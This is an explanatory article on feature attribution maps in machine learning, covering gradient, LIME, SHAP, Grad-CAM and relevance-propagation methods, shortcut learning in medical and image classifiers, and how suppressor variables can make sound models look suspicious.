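# How misread feature attribution maps lead to the rejection of good machine learning models

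## Attribution maps and the decision to reject a model

A feature attribution map gives each input to a machine learning model a score meant to show how much that input matters to the model or to one of its predictions. Developers, doctors and scientists use these maps to check models that are too complex to understand directly. When a map gives a high score to an input that seems irrelevant to the question, readers often take this as evidence against the model, and some discard or alter the model. Whether they are right depends on what the scores measure and how often good models produce strange maps.

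### Models, features and scores

Most of the models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a function until its outputs are close to those answers. The inputs are called features, and the quantity to predict is called the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network for critical care, whose features are patient characteristics such as age and pre-existing conditions and whose target is an outcome such as death. In an image, the features are usually the pixels. A useful model has to predict well for new cases, so developers keep part of the data out of training and score the model on it afterwards.

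An attribution method takes a trained model and returns an importance score for every feature. Global methods return one set of scores for the whole model, so age in the critical care example has a single score. Local methods return a new set for each input, so age may matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for the next. The coloured overlays on medical images, also known as heatmaps or saliency maps, show local scores.

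The simplest local scores are gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed how steeply a network's score for a class changes with each pixel, and ranked the pixels by the size of that change. But a gradient can be zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature contributed much to that output. To address this, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiply them by each feature's difference from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance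 Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), works backwards from the output. It divides each neuron's share of the output score among the neurons that fed it, typically in proportion to their contributions, keeping the total the same at every layer down to the pixels.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) present in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of one input by removing words or greying out image patches, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived SHAP from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes once the feature's value becomes known, averaged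 over every order in which the features could become known.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is specific to convolutional networks, which were the standard type of image network when it was introduced. It uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network has detected each learned pattern. It averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The usual reasons for preferring the result to raw gradients are that raw gradients tend to be noisy and to carry less information about the class (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). But averaging the gradients discards their positions, so the heatmap can mark regions that did not contribute to the prediction.

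These methods compute different quantities and, as Haufe and colleagues note, often give conflicting results for the same prediction. An odd score may therefore come from the method rather than the model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that empirical tests could not distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

### The radiologist's decision

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the decision with an example from mammography, in which a model diagnoses cancer from a breast X-ray. If the attribution map highlights tissue that the radiologist also identifies as cancerous, she will probably trust the diagnosis. If the map gives high scores to features she knows are unrelated to cancer, she may dismiss the model itself as wrong.

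An attribution map is suspicious when it highlights features that an expert does not expect to matter. But a radiologist who rejects a model because of one such map is drawing a conclusion about every image the model will process from a single image. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. To help users decide whether to trust a model, they proposed having them inspect several representative predictions with their explanations.

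The reaction also depends on what the radiologist knows. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may use real statistical patterns that experts do not yet know about, so an expert may reject a correct map. A radiologist can be quite sure that a metal marker on the film is not a tumour, but much less sure that a faint texture far from the tumour has no association with the disease.

Her decision has four possible outcomes.

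| | She accepts the model | She rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sound | Patients benefit from its predictions | False alarm: the clinic loses a good model, or alters it and makes it worse |
| The model is flawed | Miss: the model goes into use and fails when conditions change | The clinic avoids those failures |

A miss harms patients directly, through missed tumours or needless biopsies, and the harm may fall on particular groups or hospitals where the model's rule fails. The harm from a false alarm depends on what replaces the rejected model. It is small if another model performs equally well, but it can be as serious as the harm from a miss if the clinic uses a less accurate one. False alarms are also harder to notice, because nobody counts the tumours that the rejected model would have found. A flawed model in use leaves a record of errors that somebody may eventually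 investigate.

How much a suspicious map should lower the radiologist's confidence in a model depends on how often sound models produce one. Even if most flawed models have suspicious maps, such a map is weak evidence of a flaw when most sound models have them too. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of every 100 candidate models are flawed and that 16 of those 20 have suspicious maps. If only 4 of the 80 sound models also have them, a model with a suspicious map has an 80% chance of being flawed. If 48 of the 80 do, the chance is 25%, barely above the 20% chance before she saw the map.

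### What makes a model sound

A model is sound if it predicts well on the data it will be used on and does not depend on an association that is unlikely to hold there. A sound model need not use the features an expert would have chosen. Soundness also depends on where and for what purpose the model is used, so a model can be sound in the hospital that supplied its training data and flawed in another.

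Associations that vanish often come from a confounder, a common cause of an input feature and the target. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so a model can predict drownings from ice cream sales although neither affects the other. The prediction is useful as long as people buy ice cream mainly when it is hot, but it fails in a town where the shops give it away in winter.

A model that relies on an association of this fragile kind has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. A pupil who picks the longest answer because it is usually correct in his teacher's multiple-choice tests is also using a shortcut, which may stop working when someone else sets the test.

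A distribution shift can expose a shortcut. Such a shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the model is used on. For example, summer traffic is a shift for a forecasting model trained on school weeks. A shift harms a model's performance only if it changes the relations the model depends on.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut by training networks to tell dogs from cats with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more likely to be a dog than a random cat picture, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance, 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common in both classes, and 0.86 on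 pictures without a watermark. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 in all three conditions.

A developer who had tested only on pictures with the original imbalance would have picked the wrong networks, which scored 0.92 against 0.89 for the right ones. Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data and share its faults, so a good score on them cannot by itself show that a model is sound. This is the main reason people want to look at something besides accuracy, and attribution maps are an obvious candidate.

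### Features that help without predicting

A feature can also improve a model's predictions without being associated with the target. Such a feature, called a suppressor, lets the model subtract noise from another, informative feature. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so the model may need to adjust the blood pressure reading for age.

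In a hypothetical example, a disease is equally common at every age and raises blood pressure by 20 points. The healthy reading is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70. A reading of 140 therefore indicates disease in a 30-year-old but is normal for a 70-year-old, so blood pressure alone is not enough to diagnose the disease. Age alone does not help either, because it does not change the odds of disease. A model with both features can subtract the healthy reading for the patient's age from the measured one and diagnose the disease from the difference.

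Age influences this model's output, and an attribution map may well give it a high score. A doctor who knows that the disease strikes all ages equally would find the map suspicious. If the developer removed age at her request, the model's diagnoses would get worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite error. When a disease marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls a high score for a suppressor a false-positive attribution.

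Confounding and suppression have different causal structures. In the drowning example, hot weather affects both the feature and the target. In the blood pressure example, age and the disease both affect blood pressure, the informative feature, but age does not affect the disease, which is the target. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, observe that attribution methods do not distinguish the two cases in practice. The difference matters a good deal when deciding whether to reject a model because, as Clark and colleagues note, unstable confounding can hurt a model on new data, whereas suppression often helps it. But the adjustment for age works only where blood pressure rises with age in roughly the way it did in the training data.

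The confusion comes from two meanings of "importance", which Wilming, Budding and colleagues separate. A feature can be important because it influences the model's output, or because it is statistically associated with the target. Blood pressure is important in both senses, but age only in the first. They argue that an attribution method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is important in the second sense, a requirement that Haufe and colleagues call the statistical association property. Most popular methods do not meet this requirement.

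### Three views of a suspicious map

Researchers disagree about what the radiologist should do. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a suspicious map is a reason to reject the model, because an expert who knows the subject can spot a bad rule that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal. Haufe and colleagues hold that the map cannot settle whether to reject the model, because even the best possible model can have a suspicious map. They can prove for simple cases that the best possible model must give weight to suppressors. Another view is that the scores correctly show what influenced the output, and the reader is wrong to treat them as claims about the disease.

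## The view that a suspicious map is reason to reject the model

The main argument for rejecting a model over a suspicious map is that an expert may notice a shortcut that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal. Much of the support for this argument comes from examples in which a map showed that a model had learned a bad rule.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

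They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the LIME explanation for each picture, which showed the image patches that counted most towards the prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

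The explanations clearly helped the students identify the rule. But the researchers already knew that the classifier relied on snow, from how they had built it and from its behaviour on the 60 extra photographs. The experiment also included no good model. Students who would distrust any classifier after seeing an odd explanation would have done just as well, so the result does not show how often people would wrongly reject a good model.

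Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence for this view, because general distrust could not have produced the right answer. The classifiers had to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contained headers and author names that gave away the topic but would not help classify text from elsewhere. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of these clues removed, then tested both on new web pages about the two subjects.

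| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

People without machine learning expertise, recruited online, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They usually chose the cleaned classifier, whereas a developer going by held-out accuracy would have chosen the other. The bad clues were words, and it is easier for an ordinary reader to recognise that a word is irrelevant to religion than for a radiologist to judge whether a patch of grey tissue is relevant to a diagnosis.

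### The source tag in the horse pictures

In both experiments, the researchers knew about the fault beforehand. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported a fault that had gone unnoticed. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

One study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network. For the Fisher vector classifier, some maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text credited the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse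 pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to sort them. It computes a map for every picture of interest, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. The clustering produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two successive ones indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then needs to look only at the groups. The horse maps formed four groups: one for horses and riders, one for tags in portrait pictures, one for tags in landscape pictures, and one for wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

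The method also found a fault in the neural network, whose horse maps had looked fine. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the borders of the pictures. Aeroplane pictures mostly had plain blue borders, and the network had learned to use the padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps by hand.

They checked their findings by altering the images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, the label changed to "horse". Changing the padding strongly affected the neural network's output for aeroplanes.

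These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because each one changes a single thing in the picture and shows how the prediction changes. The maps were valuable because they helped the researchers choose what to edit, but a controlled retest by Clark and colleagues casts doubt on whether such maps can distinguish a watermark that a model relies on from one that is merely conspicuous.

### The argument in steps

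The case against the horse classifier can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier uses the source tag.
2. It uses the tag because tags and horses go together in the training pictures.
3. Tags and horses will not go together in the pictures the classifier will meet in use.
4. So the classifier will do badly there, and the developer should reject it.

A map can support step 1 under certain conditions. To confirm that a model relies on a visible artefact, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise computing the map for an input that contains the artefact and for the class the artefact goes with. A map of an untagged horse picture would not have shown the tag. They found attribution maps less effective for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

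Step 2 is a claim about the dataset. A local map describes one prediction, so it cannot show how often a feature and the target occur together. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 either. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, so a feature that the model uses heavily probably helps reduce them, but a feature can help without being associated with the target, as age does in the blood pressure example. To establish step 2, someone has to compare how often the feature occurs in each class, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues learned that the tags were distinctive of horses.

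Step 3 depends on where the model will be used. Tags and hurdles can look equally odd on a map of a horse classifier, but riders also jump hurdles outside PASCAL VOC, while the tags are an accident of how that dataset was assembled. Adebayo and colleagues say that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

Lapuschkin and colleagues give another example in which whether a model is acceptable depends on where it is used. A neural network trained to play a pinball video game stopped using the flippers and scored by repeatedly nudging the table. Its maps stopped highlighting the flippers, which a pinball player would find suspicious. The strategy works very well in the current game. It would fail if an update penalised nudging, and a real pinball machine would end the turn after a few hard shoves.

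Step 4 also depends on what would replace the model. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may still outperform the available alternatives, and rejecting it would then leave users worse off. The developer therefore needs to know how well each candidate works in the intended setting.

Supporters of rejection can reply that an expert often supplies steps 2 and 3 herself as soon as she sees the map. She already knows, for example, that a line of text is not part of a horse. Supporters can also point out that a developer may have no data from elsewhere to test the model on, and that he could not tell from a poor result what went wrong. This argument is good when the marked feature is an obvious artefact and the developer can check it by editing a few images. It is much weaker when the expert merely fails to recognise the feature, because she then has little basis for saying that the association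 will vanish.

### Shortcuts in hospital models

In medicine, some of the clearest evidence of shortcuts has come from test sets. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. This made the hospital a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

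A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined. It scored much lower on images from each hospital alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, and it scored 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues attribute the high combined score to the network's ability to adjust its predictions to each hospital's pneumonia rate.

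To test this explanation, they built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.641 on images from Indiana. This experiment did not require a map, and it is strong evidence for steps 2 and 3.

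The study's heatmaps came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to identify which hospital an image came from. This network was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The images therefore contain clues about the hospital, but heatmaps from this network cannot show whether the pneumonia network used the token.

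The researchers also divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could therefore have identified the hospital from most of the image, including the lungs, so a map that highlighted the lungs would not have ruled out the shortcut.

The pneumonia study also shows why step 4 needs a comparison. The network trained on both hospitals had learned a shortcut, but it scored 0.815 in Indiana, while a network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.756 and one trained only on NIH images scored 0.725. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, a clinic there that rejected the first network for its shortcut and adopted one of the others might well have chosen a worse model.

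Several of the same researchers used another kind of test in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They trained a network on hip X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Networks trained on the same images could identify the scanner model almost perfectly and predict fairly well whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). Most of the patient and hospital variables in the study were associated with fracture.

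The researchers then built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures on more and more variables. A network that detects the fracture itself should do about equally well on all of them.

| Variables matched between patients with and without fractures | AUROC of the fracture network |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All recorded patient variables, such as a recent fall | 0.67 |
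| Patient variables and hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

Once both sets of variables were matched, the network did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that these variables were the main source of its predictions. When they ran the same kind of test on a hip fracture network from an earlier study by Gale and colleagues, its score stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match. Matching can therefore provide evidence for a model as well as against it.

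A matched test set shows what a model relies on, but not that the association will vanish. If a hospital keeps its scanners and procedures, the fracture network may predict just as well next year. There can still be a reason to reject such a model. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network meant to detect collapsed lungs that instead learns to detect the chest tubes doctors insert to treat them. It might do well on data from many hospitals but be useless in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

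Clark and colleagues cite 2021 research on COVID-19 X-rays by DeGrave and colleagues to support the point that models relying on a confounder can perform poorly once the association shifts or disappears.

### How researchers read maps today

Recent medical studies often use maps to support a model. This relies on the same kind of inference as rejecting one, because a map that highlights the right place seems to count in a model's favour if highlighting the wrong place counts against it.

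In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect liver tumours that had spread from bowel cancer, and obtained an AUROC of 0.90. They report that Grad-CAM maps corresponded closely to the tumours in high-confidence predictions, and describe the system as interpretable. But that is weak evidence that the maps would do so in uncertain cases, where a doctor most needs help. The model's results on patients from a separate public collection are better evidence of whether it will work elsewhere. It detected 85% of the cases there, but every patient had the disease, so the test could not reveal false positives.

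Grad-CAM can also be used to investigate a model's errors. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) compared three networks for mammograms and applied Grad-CAM both to confident correct predictions and to serious mistakes, such as cancers classified as normal. The best network was 98.7% accurate on held-out images, which came from the same pool of three mammogram collections as the training images. If the share of cancers differs between the collections, a network could gain accuracy by recognising the collection, as the pneumonia network did with hospitals. Testing on images from a fourth source would be a better check for this than a map.

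Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) interpret their maps more cautiously in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, a study of enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They found that Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the outline of the heart, not implanted devices such as pacemakers. They call the maps "hypothesis-generating" evidence and note that the impression depends on which examples one looks at, but they also say the maps suggest the model relied mainly on the shape of the heart.

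The same study contains a stronger reason to doubt that the model used pacemakers as a shortcut. The researchers had matched the patients with and without enlarged hearts on ten variables, including device type, so 10.1% of the patients with enlarged hearts had a cardiac device, against 9.6% of the others. A model trained on these images would have gained almost nothing by using the device to predict the diagnosis. Step 2 would therefore have failed for pacemakers even if a map had highlighted one.

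### Altering a model because of its map

A developer who accepts the argument for rejection can remove the suspicious feature and retrain the model instead of discarding it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using their groups of maps to improve either the model or the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a simple version of feature removal and retraining on the worse of their two religion classifiers.

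The researchers showed ten online workers the words that had most influenced the classifier in ten posts, and asked them to mark the words it should not use. They retrained the classifier without those words, separately for each worker, and passed every new version to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. On average, the workers' changes improved accuracy on web pages the workers had never seen. Each worker needed under four minutes per round. When the researchers chose the posts to cover as many of the classifier's important words as possible, the workers removed about 200 words in all, and at least half of them agreed on 174.

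Map-based repair succeeded here because the classifier was already known to be flawed and the workers were mostly right about which words were irrelevant. The new web pages also provided an independent check on the result. Without such a check, a developer who removes a suspicious feature may see held-out accuracy fall and take the drop as the expected result of removing a shortcut. But accuracy would also fall if the feature had been a suppressor, in which case removing it would have damaged a sound model.

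## The view that the best possible model can have a suspicious map

A group of researchers around Stefan Haufe, at the Technical University of Berlin and Germany's national metrology institute, holds that a suspicious map is not enough to decide whether to reject a model. To support this view, the group has worked out two examples small enough to calculate exactly how much damage removing a suppressor does.

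### A classifier with two features

Haufe and colleagues start from a target Z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose that +1 means a patient has a disease and −1 means she does not. A model has two measurements to go on:

X₁ = Z + H₁

X₂ = H₂

Here H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise terms with mean zero, variances s₁² and s₂², and correlation c. In vector notation, this is X = aZ + H, with a = (1, 0) because the disease affects only the first measurement.

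X₂ has the same distribution in ill and healthy patients, so it is useless for diagnosis on its own. But if c is not zero, X₂ contains information about the noise in X₁. For example, the measurements could come from two sensors exposed to the same electrical interference, with only the X₁ sensor also picking up the disease.

The best classifier for these data is linear, because both groups have normally distributed measurements with the same variances and correlation. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and predicts disease if the sum is above zero. Only the ratio of the weights affects the predictions, so we can give X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of −k. The sum is then

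X₁ − kX₂ = Z + (H₁ − kH₂)

The disease contributes +1 or −1 whatever k is, so the best k is the one that leaves the least noise in the brackets. The variance of that noise is

s₁² − 2kc·s₁s₂ + k²s₂²

which is smallest when k = c·s₁/s₂. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂), as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also derive by another route. These weights reduce the noise variance from s₁² to s₁²(1 − c²).

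Their illustrations use variances of 0.8 and 0.5. With c = 0.8, the optimal weights are 1 and about −1.01. The accuracies below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments. The classifier is wrong when the remaining noise outweighs the disease's contribution, so its accuracy is the probability that a normal variable with the variance of that noise stays below 1.

| Measurements used | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 patients |
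|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 96.9% | 31 |
| X₁ alone | 86.8% | 132 |
| X₂ alone | 50% | 500 |

An auditor who knows that X₂ is unrelated to the disease would see that it has a slightly larger weight than X₁. If she rejects the model for "relying on" X₂ and has it retrained without X₂, the error rate rises from about 3% to 13%.

Suppose a patient's measurements are X₁ = 0.3 and X₂ = 1.1. Going by X₁ alone, she has about a 68% chance of having the disease. But the high X₂ suggests that interference has pushed X₁ up. The weighted sum is 0.3 − 1.11 = −0.81, and the chance that she is healthy is over 99%. An attribution method that multiplies each weight by the feature's value would give X₁ a score of 0.30 and X₂ a score of −1.11. On the resulting map, X₂ would look like an irrelevant measurement that had decided the diagnosis, when it had probably prevented a wrong one.

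The cost of removing X₂ depends heavily on the correlation. The same calculation with other values of c gives the following results.

| Correlation c | Optimal weight on X₂ | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | −0.38 | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.63 | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| 0.8 | −1.01 | 96.9% | 86.8% |

At a correlation of 0.3, X₂ already has a noticeable weight, but removing it lowers performance by only about one percentage point. The argument therefore matters much more in practice when suppressors are strong.

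The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how useful the feature is. The accuracy depends on s₁ and c, but the weight also depends on s₂. Recording X₂ in units ten times as large would make its weight ten times as large without changing any prediction. Looking only at the features with the largest weights does not help either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues give a case, with noise variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, in which the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

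### A feature that has weight but does not affect the output

The second example of Haufe and colleagues is simpler. The first feature is X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is independent of it. The best model gives both features a weight of 1 and recovers the target exactly:

X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

X₂ has as much weight as X₁, yet the output does not vary with it in real cases. When X₂ rises by 5 in the real world, X₁ falls by 5 and the sum stays the same. But if someone edits the input to raise X₂ by 5 and leaves X₁ alone, the output rises by 5. Many attribution methods rely on such edits, so they report an influence that never appears among real cases. Haufe and colleagues say such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

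This matters when the feature is one a model is not supposed to use, such as sex in hiring. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute in order to remove its effect from other features. Suppose women and men perform equally well in a job, but managers rate women 10 points lower for the same work. A model that predicts performance from ratings and sex would add 10 points to the women's ratings, and its predictions would be the same on average for women and men. A map would mark sex as important. If an auditor removed sex from the model for that reason, its predictions would reproduce the managers' bias.

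### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues define the statistical association property formally. An attribution method has this property if it gives scores significantly different from zero only to features that are statistically associated with the target. X₂ is independent of the target in both examples, so a method with this property must give it a score of zero.

Under this requirement, a method may still leave out features associated with the target, because a model need not use all of them. The requirement is also only a minimum, so a method that meets it could still mark a shortcut, such as the source tag in the horse pictures.

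Haufe and colleagues credit Kindermans and colleagues (2018) with showing that, for a linear model, gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the model's weights, so neither method has the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues then worked out how a longer list of methods behaves in the first example. The following methods all generally give X₂ a nonzero score when the noise is correlated.

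| Method | Where the score for X₂ comes from |
|---|---|
| Gradients | The slope of the output with respect to X₂, which is its weight |
| LIME | The coefficient of a linear model fitted to a model that is already linear |
| Integrated gradients | The weight multiplied by the difference between X₂ and the baseline |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | The weight multiplied by the difference between X₂ and its average |
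| SHAP, allowing for correlated features | The change in the expected output when X₂ becomes known after X₁ |
| Permutation importance | The increase in error when X₂'s values are in random order |
| Partial dependence plots | The slope of the average output as X₂ changes and X₁ keeps its usual range of values |
| Counterfactual explanations | The closest input with the opposite prediction, which differs in both features |

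The second version of SHAP usually gives X₂ a nonzero attribution, which is surprising because that version takes the correlation into account. If X₂ becomes known first, the expected output does not change. If X₂ becomes known after X₁, it reveals how much of X₁ was noise, and the expected output changes. SHAP averages the two cases.

The other methods in the table fail mainly because they evaluate the model without accounting for how its features occur together in the data. The same weights can be optimal for very different data. Suppose X₂ were instead a second symptom, with independent noise, that falls when the disease is present. With suitable variances, the best weights could again be 1 and −1.01, but X₂ would now itself be a sign of the disease. The two models are identical, so any method that uses only the model must produce the same map for both, and that map cannot show whether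 X₂ is a symptom or a suppressor.

Some methods do give X₂ a score of zero in this example, and all of them use the training data. The activation pattern measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output. The M-plot shows the average output for real cases with a given value of X₂, which is the same for every value because the optimal weights remove everything from the output that varies with X₂. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) calculates how much that average varies. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues caution that M-plots can mislead when two features interact, so their success in a linear example does not show that they work in general.

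### Simple models have the same problem

Using a model simple enough to read directly, as people who distrust attribution maps often recommend, does not solve the problem. The classifier in the first example has only two weights, which anyone can read without an attribution method, and the weight on X₂ is still misleading. Limiting the number of features does not solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues agree that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but note that any remaining feature may be a suppressor.

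Generalised additive models, another popular choice, add up one curve for each feature, so a doctor can see from the curve for age how the model's output changes with age. A linear model is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, so the example applies to additive models too. The curve for X₂ is a sloping line, which looks like evidence of a relationship between X₂ and the disease. Haufe and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of additive models that found similar misinterpretations. The usual reading of these curves assumes that the features are independent of each other.

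A clinic that switched to a transparent model would see its exact weights or curves, but would still need to know how the features are related in the data before it could interpret them. This weakens the reply that suspicious maps are merely a fault of crude attribution methods and that clinics should use transparent models instead.

### Tests on images with known answers

The two-feature examples prove that the problem can occur, but they do not show how badly attribution methods perform with many features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the target. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which was a random quantity unrelated to the class, affected patches in the upper left and upper right. The upper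 right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect on the other 200. They then measured how well each attribution method separated the pixels associated with the class from the rest, using AUROC, which here is the chance that an associated pixel gets a higher score than an unassociated one.

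LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median of about 0.6, not much better than guessing. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. The activation pattern, FIRM and two extensions of the activation pattern to neural networks (PatternNet and PatternAttribution) came close to a perfect score when the signal was strongest. In the maps from one dataset, permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner a much higher score than the lower left. A reader would conclude that the classifier was using the wrong half of the image, although it classified almost every image correctly.

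PatternNet and PatternAttribution succeeded, but their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and bore little resemblance to the image. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. Such a map can correctly show which pixels are associated with the target and still reveal little about why the model made a particular prediction.

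In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the approach to neural networks and nonlinear problems. They created four classification problems using 64 × 64 pixel images that contained T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris.

| Problem | Difference between the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background |
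| Moving shapes | A T or an L in a random position and rotation |
| Combination | Both shapes appear; in one class they have the same sign (both added or both subtracted), in the other they have opposite signs |

Each problem had three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and greyscale photographs. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the pixels next to a shape reveal much of the noise inside it, which makes them suppressors. The researchers generated 40,000 images for each dataset and used linear models and two kinds of neural network. They compared sixteen attribution methods on test images that the models had classified correctly.

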